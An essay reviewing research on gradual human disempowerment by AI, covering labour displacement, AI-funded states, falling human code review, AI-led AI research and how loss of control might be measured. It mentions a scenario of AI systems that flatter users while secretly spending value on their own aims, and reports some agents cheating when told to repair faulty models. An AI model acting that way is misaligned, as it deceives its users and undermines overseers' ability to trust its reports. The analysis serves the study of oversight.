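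Nobody has seen an economy that doesn't need workers, so Kulveit and colleagues look for a partial precedent in rentier states, whose governments are funded largely by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. People who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the groups it needs, such as the army and the elite. Irwin and colleagues name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples, and expect governments that tax AI instead of workers to have less reason to look after their people.

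They also cite a formula, from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, for the most that a government can raise by taxing work:

maximum labour tax ÷ GDP = labour's share of income ÷ (1 + ε × labour's share of income)

Here ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. For an illustrative ε of 0.5, the limits are as follows.

| Labour's share of income | Most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of GDP |
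|---|---|
| 60% | 46% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 10% | 9.5% |

In the top row, a government that spends 35% of GDP could in principle pay for everything by taxing work. In the other two rows, it would also have to tax something else, and AI companies would be an obvious choice.

The comparison with oil states supports the idea that a government's sources of money influence whom it listens to, but doesn't show that they determine it. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that already work may survive a change in revenue. Today's democracies would enter an AI economy with such institutions. But oil states still need people as soldiers, police and civil servants, and AI might replace many of these workers too. A government funded by AI might therefore become more independent of its citizens than oil states are.

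This also complicates the usual remedy of taxing AI and sharing out the proceeds. Irwin and colleagues want a tax on the final use of AI services, passed before governments lose the incentive to pass it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution shifts the burden onto the state. People would depend on the government for their income while no longer funding it, which would give the government power over them. A tax may be necessary to prevent poverty and still fail to protect democracy.

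### Whether the control passes to machines or to owners

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, makes the most detailed case against the thesis. In the table above, people direct £180 of £1,000, which leaves £820 for AI systems to spend. The critic asks why that money wouldn't belong to people. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the machines' human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. Competition also gives an owner no reason to let an AI system keep its earnings, because a system that works for its owner's profit competes just as well.

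One critic thinks most people could lose their economic power to a few dozen owners, executives and officials. The critic doesn't see how that small group would then lose control if their AI systems were honest and warned them of what was coming. The critic guesses that a world where everyone loses power even though AI is aligned is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

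Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this in their original argument. They cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't guarantee power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that owners could supervise AI labour that is too fast and complex to follow. Someone whose AI manager makes every investment still owns the shares, but may not be directing anything. In a later post, *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, Kulveit sums up the core claim by saying that civilisation serves people mostly because people are useful to it.

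The aristocracy example is a weaker answer than it looks, because the aristocrats lost out to other people. The supervision argument is better, but it assumes that AI managers would fail to represent their owners' interests, so it still depends on misalignment. The critic accepts this version as coherent. In one scenario in the notes, about 20 companies sell AI systems that don't seek power but flatter their users and spend over 99% of the value they produce on their own aims, which users prefer not to hear about. The critic finds this scenario more convincing than expected, but still not very likely.

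Job displacement could help a few owners gain control of everything, which would be terrible for everyone else. But this would not be loss of control in the strict sense, because the owners would still be directing the AI systems. The difference matters because ownership rules, taxes and voting rights address the concentration of power among people, but they don't help if nobody can direct the systems.

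### Whether people would reverse it

An employer who replaces staff with software can usually cancel the contract and hire people again, and past automation has left people that choice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic way to regain it. Delegating work does not by itself meet this definition, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. In the early stages, people may also lose jobs mainly to other people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent agents, and a person is still in charge of those teams.

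Competition and the loss of skills could make the choice harder to reverse. A firm that rehires people while its rivals do not may lose business, and Kulveit and colleagues think that those who resist handing over decisions will eventually lose out to those who don't. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations which replace workers, especially beginners, save money now but lose the expertise they need to run complex systems later. Firms that stop hiring juniors for exposed jobs, as the payroll studies suggest some have, may have few experienced people to hire in ten years. Kulveit and colleagues add that people will stop training for work they expect machines to take, so skills may decline even before the machines can do the job.

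In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises such scenarios from a sociological perspective for treating the public as an onlooker. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but little that would slow the process down. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also expects results to differ between the European Union, China and the United States because their institutions are so different.

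Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt, but expect AI-assisted police and surveillance to make it ineffective. That may be true at a late stage, but it doesn't explain why people would wait until then to resist. Early resistance might also fail, as Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Job losses may be the part of gradual disempowerment that people are most likely to notice and oppose, because a dismissed worker knows that something has changed, while a manager who has stopped reading the reports she signs may not.

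The notes on the Alignment Forum similarly argue that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. The critic thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could even be an improvement, because people often make bad decisions. This is a reasonable point about the quality of decisions, but people would still need to be able to tell whether the AI is well aligned.

### When code outgrows its reviewers

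Software development offers unusually good evidence on what happens to checking when AI takes over the work being checked. Developers submit code in batches called pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before the code becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests per engineer.

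The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and each reviewer had about twice as many to review as before. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. More of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

The fall from 89% to 68% understates the change, because the total also grew. Suppose that a team goes from 1,000 pull requests a month to 2,000:

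- Before: 11% of 1,000 = 110 pull requests that no person reviewed
- After: 32% of 2,000 = 640 pull requests that no person reviewed

People would review more code than before (1,360 pull requests instead of 890), but nearly six times as much would go into the product without human review.

Competition and targets can lead people to check AI's work less, even if nobody loses a job. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two to check. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, checking goes from a fifth of the total time to two-thirds. Faster writing can then save at most one more hour, so the obvious way to save more time is to shorten the checking. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reports that human code review has become the bottleneck in its own work. Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described a similar pressure,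 and the interviews suggested that growing volume leads people to use AI for reviewing.

The evidence that anything went wrong is weaker. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, or in fixes after release. AI reviewers may be good at finding bugs. But reversals reflect only the faults that somebody notices, and developers also learn how their colleagues' code works by reviewing it, which they don't do when AI reviews it for them. The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on its use, and developers chose when to start and how much to use it. He and colleagues treat their estimates of the effect on output as closer to an upper bound than an average.

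Other data show a smaller change in human review in most places and a larger one among the heaviest users of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, a rate that hardly changed after early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the data by contributor removed this gap. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, to below 30%. Existing habits therefore account for roughly 30 points of their present gap from everyone else, and AI might explain the further fall of at least 20 points.

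In *Level Up!*, 89% of developers said they check whether AI's comments on code are valid, and 79% use AI to understand changes or guide their own review. People may find more problems when they review with AI's help than when they review alone. The case for concern is strongest where people approve work they haven't read, and the number of reviews doesn't measure how often that happens.

### When AI does the research on AI

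AI research is the other kind of work in which displacement bears directly on control, because the researchers who build a system are among the people best placed to understand and correct it. According to Anthropic's figure from September 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic says the share was under 1% in February.

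If that growth is real, it is remarkably fast, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in those models' judgement could affect the figure. Claude does this work under human supervision, and leading a piece of work doesn't mean deciding what the company should work on. Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure lost jobs. If the total amount of research grew by 35% between February and August, people would still be leading about as much of it as before. Outsiders can't easily check any of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

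Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a future, as The Decoder summarises it, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more while people keep control of the direction. In another of its scenarios, AI systems take over their own improvement. The first scenario would be mass job displacement without loss of control over AI, at least if 100 people can really direct that much work. Each person would be responsible for what 100 people used to do, and couldn't read most of it. Their control would depend on other AI systems reporting accurately, which can't be taken for granted, since a few Anthropic agents cheated when told to repair faulty models.

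### What would count as evidence

Looking for firms that have lost both jobs and oversight would not show that one causes the other. Suppose that half of all firms face strong competition and that 40% of these replace staff with AI. Suppose that 40% also stop checking AI's work properly, and that the two decisions are unrelated. Among firms under weak competition, both figures are 10%. Counting all firms together:

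- Firms that replaced staff: 8.5% of all firms did both, out of 25% that replaced staff, so 34% stopped checking properly.
- Firms that did not: 16.5% out of 75%, so 22% stopped checking properly.

In this example, firms that replaced staff appear 50% more likely to lose oversight, even though displacement has no effect on it. The difference disappears if researchers compare only firms under the same competitive pressure. If a difference remained after the same comparison in real data, that would support the idea that displacement leads to loss of control. The payroll and Danish studies can't settle this because they measured employment, not who checked the work.

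The answer would also affect policy. If competition causes both job displacement and loss of control, a law against AI layoffs would protect incomes but do little for control, since the remaining staff could still approve everything without reading it. Requiring someone to understand certain decisions before approving them would protect control and might also save some jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and whether elections and other democratic procedures still change what governments do. Labour's share alone is a poor guide. It could fall while voters and owners remain firmly in charge, or stay high while employees follow AI advice they can't assess. Direct measures of influence would be more informative:

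- how often people overrule an AI system, and whether they catch faults that someone has planted in its work;
- how long an organisation would need to resume a task without the system, and whether enough trained people remain to do it;
- whether governments that come to rely less on taxing wages also become less responsive to voters, compared with similar governments that do not.

Organisations could run drills, as hospitals do for power cuts, to measure how long staff would need to resume a task. An office that could process claims by hand again within a week has displaced workers but could still take the decisions back. If the drill took longer each year and the office could no longer recruit people who knew the work, that would be good evidence that displacement was reducing its control.
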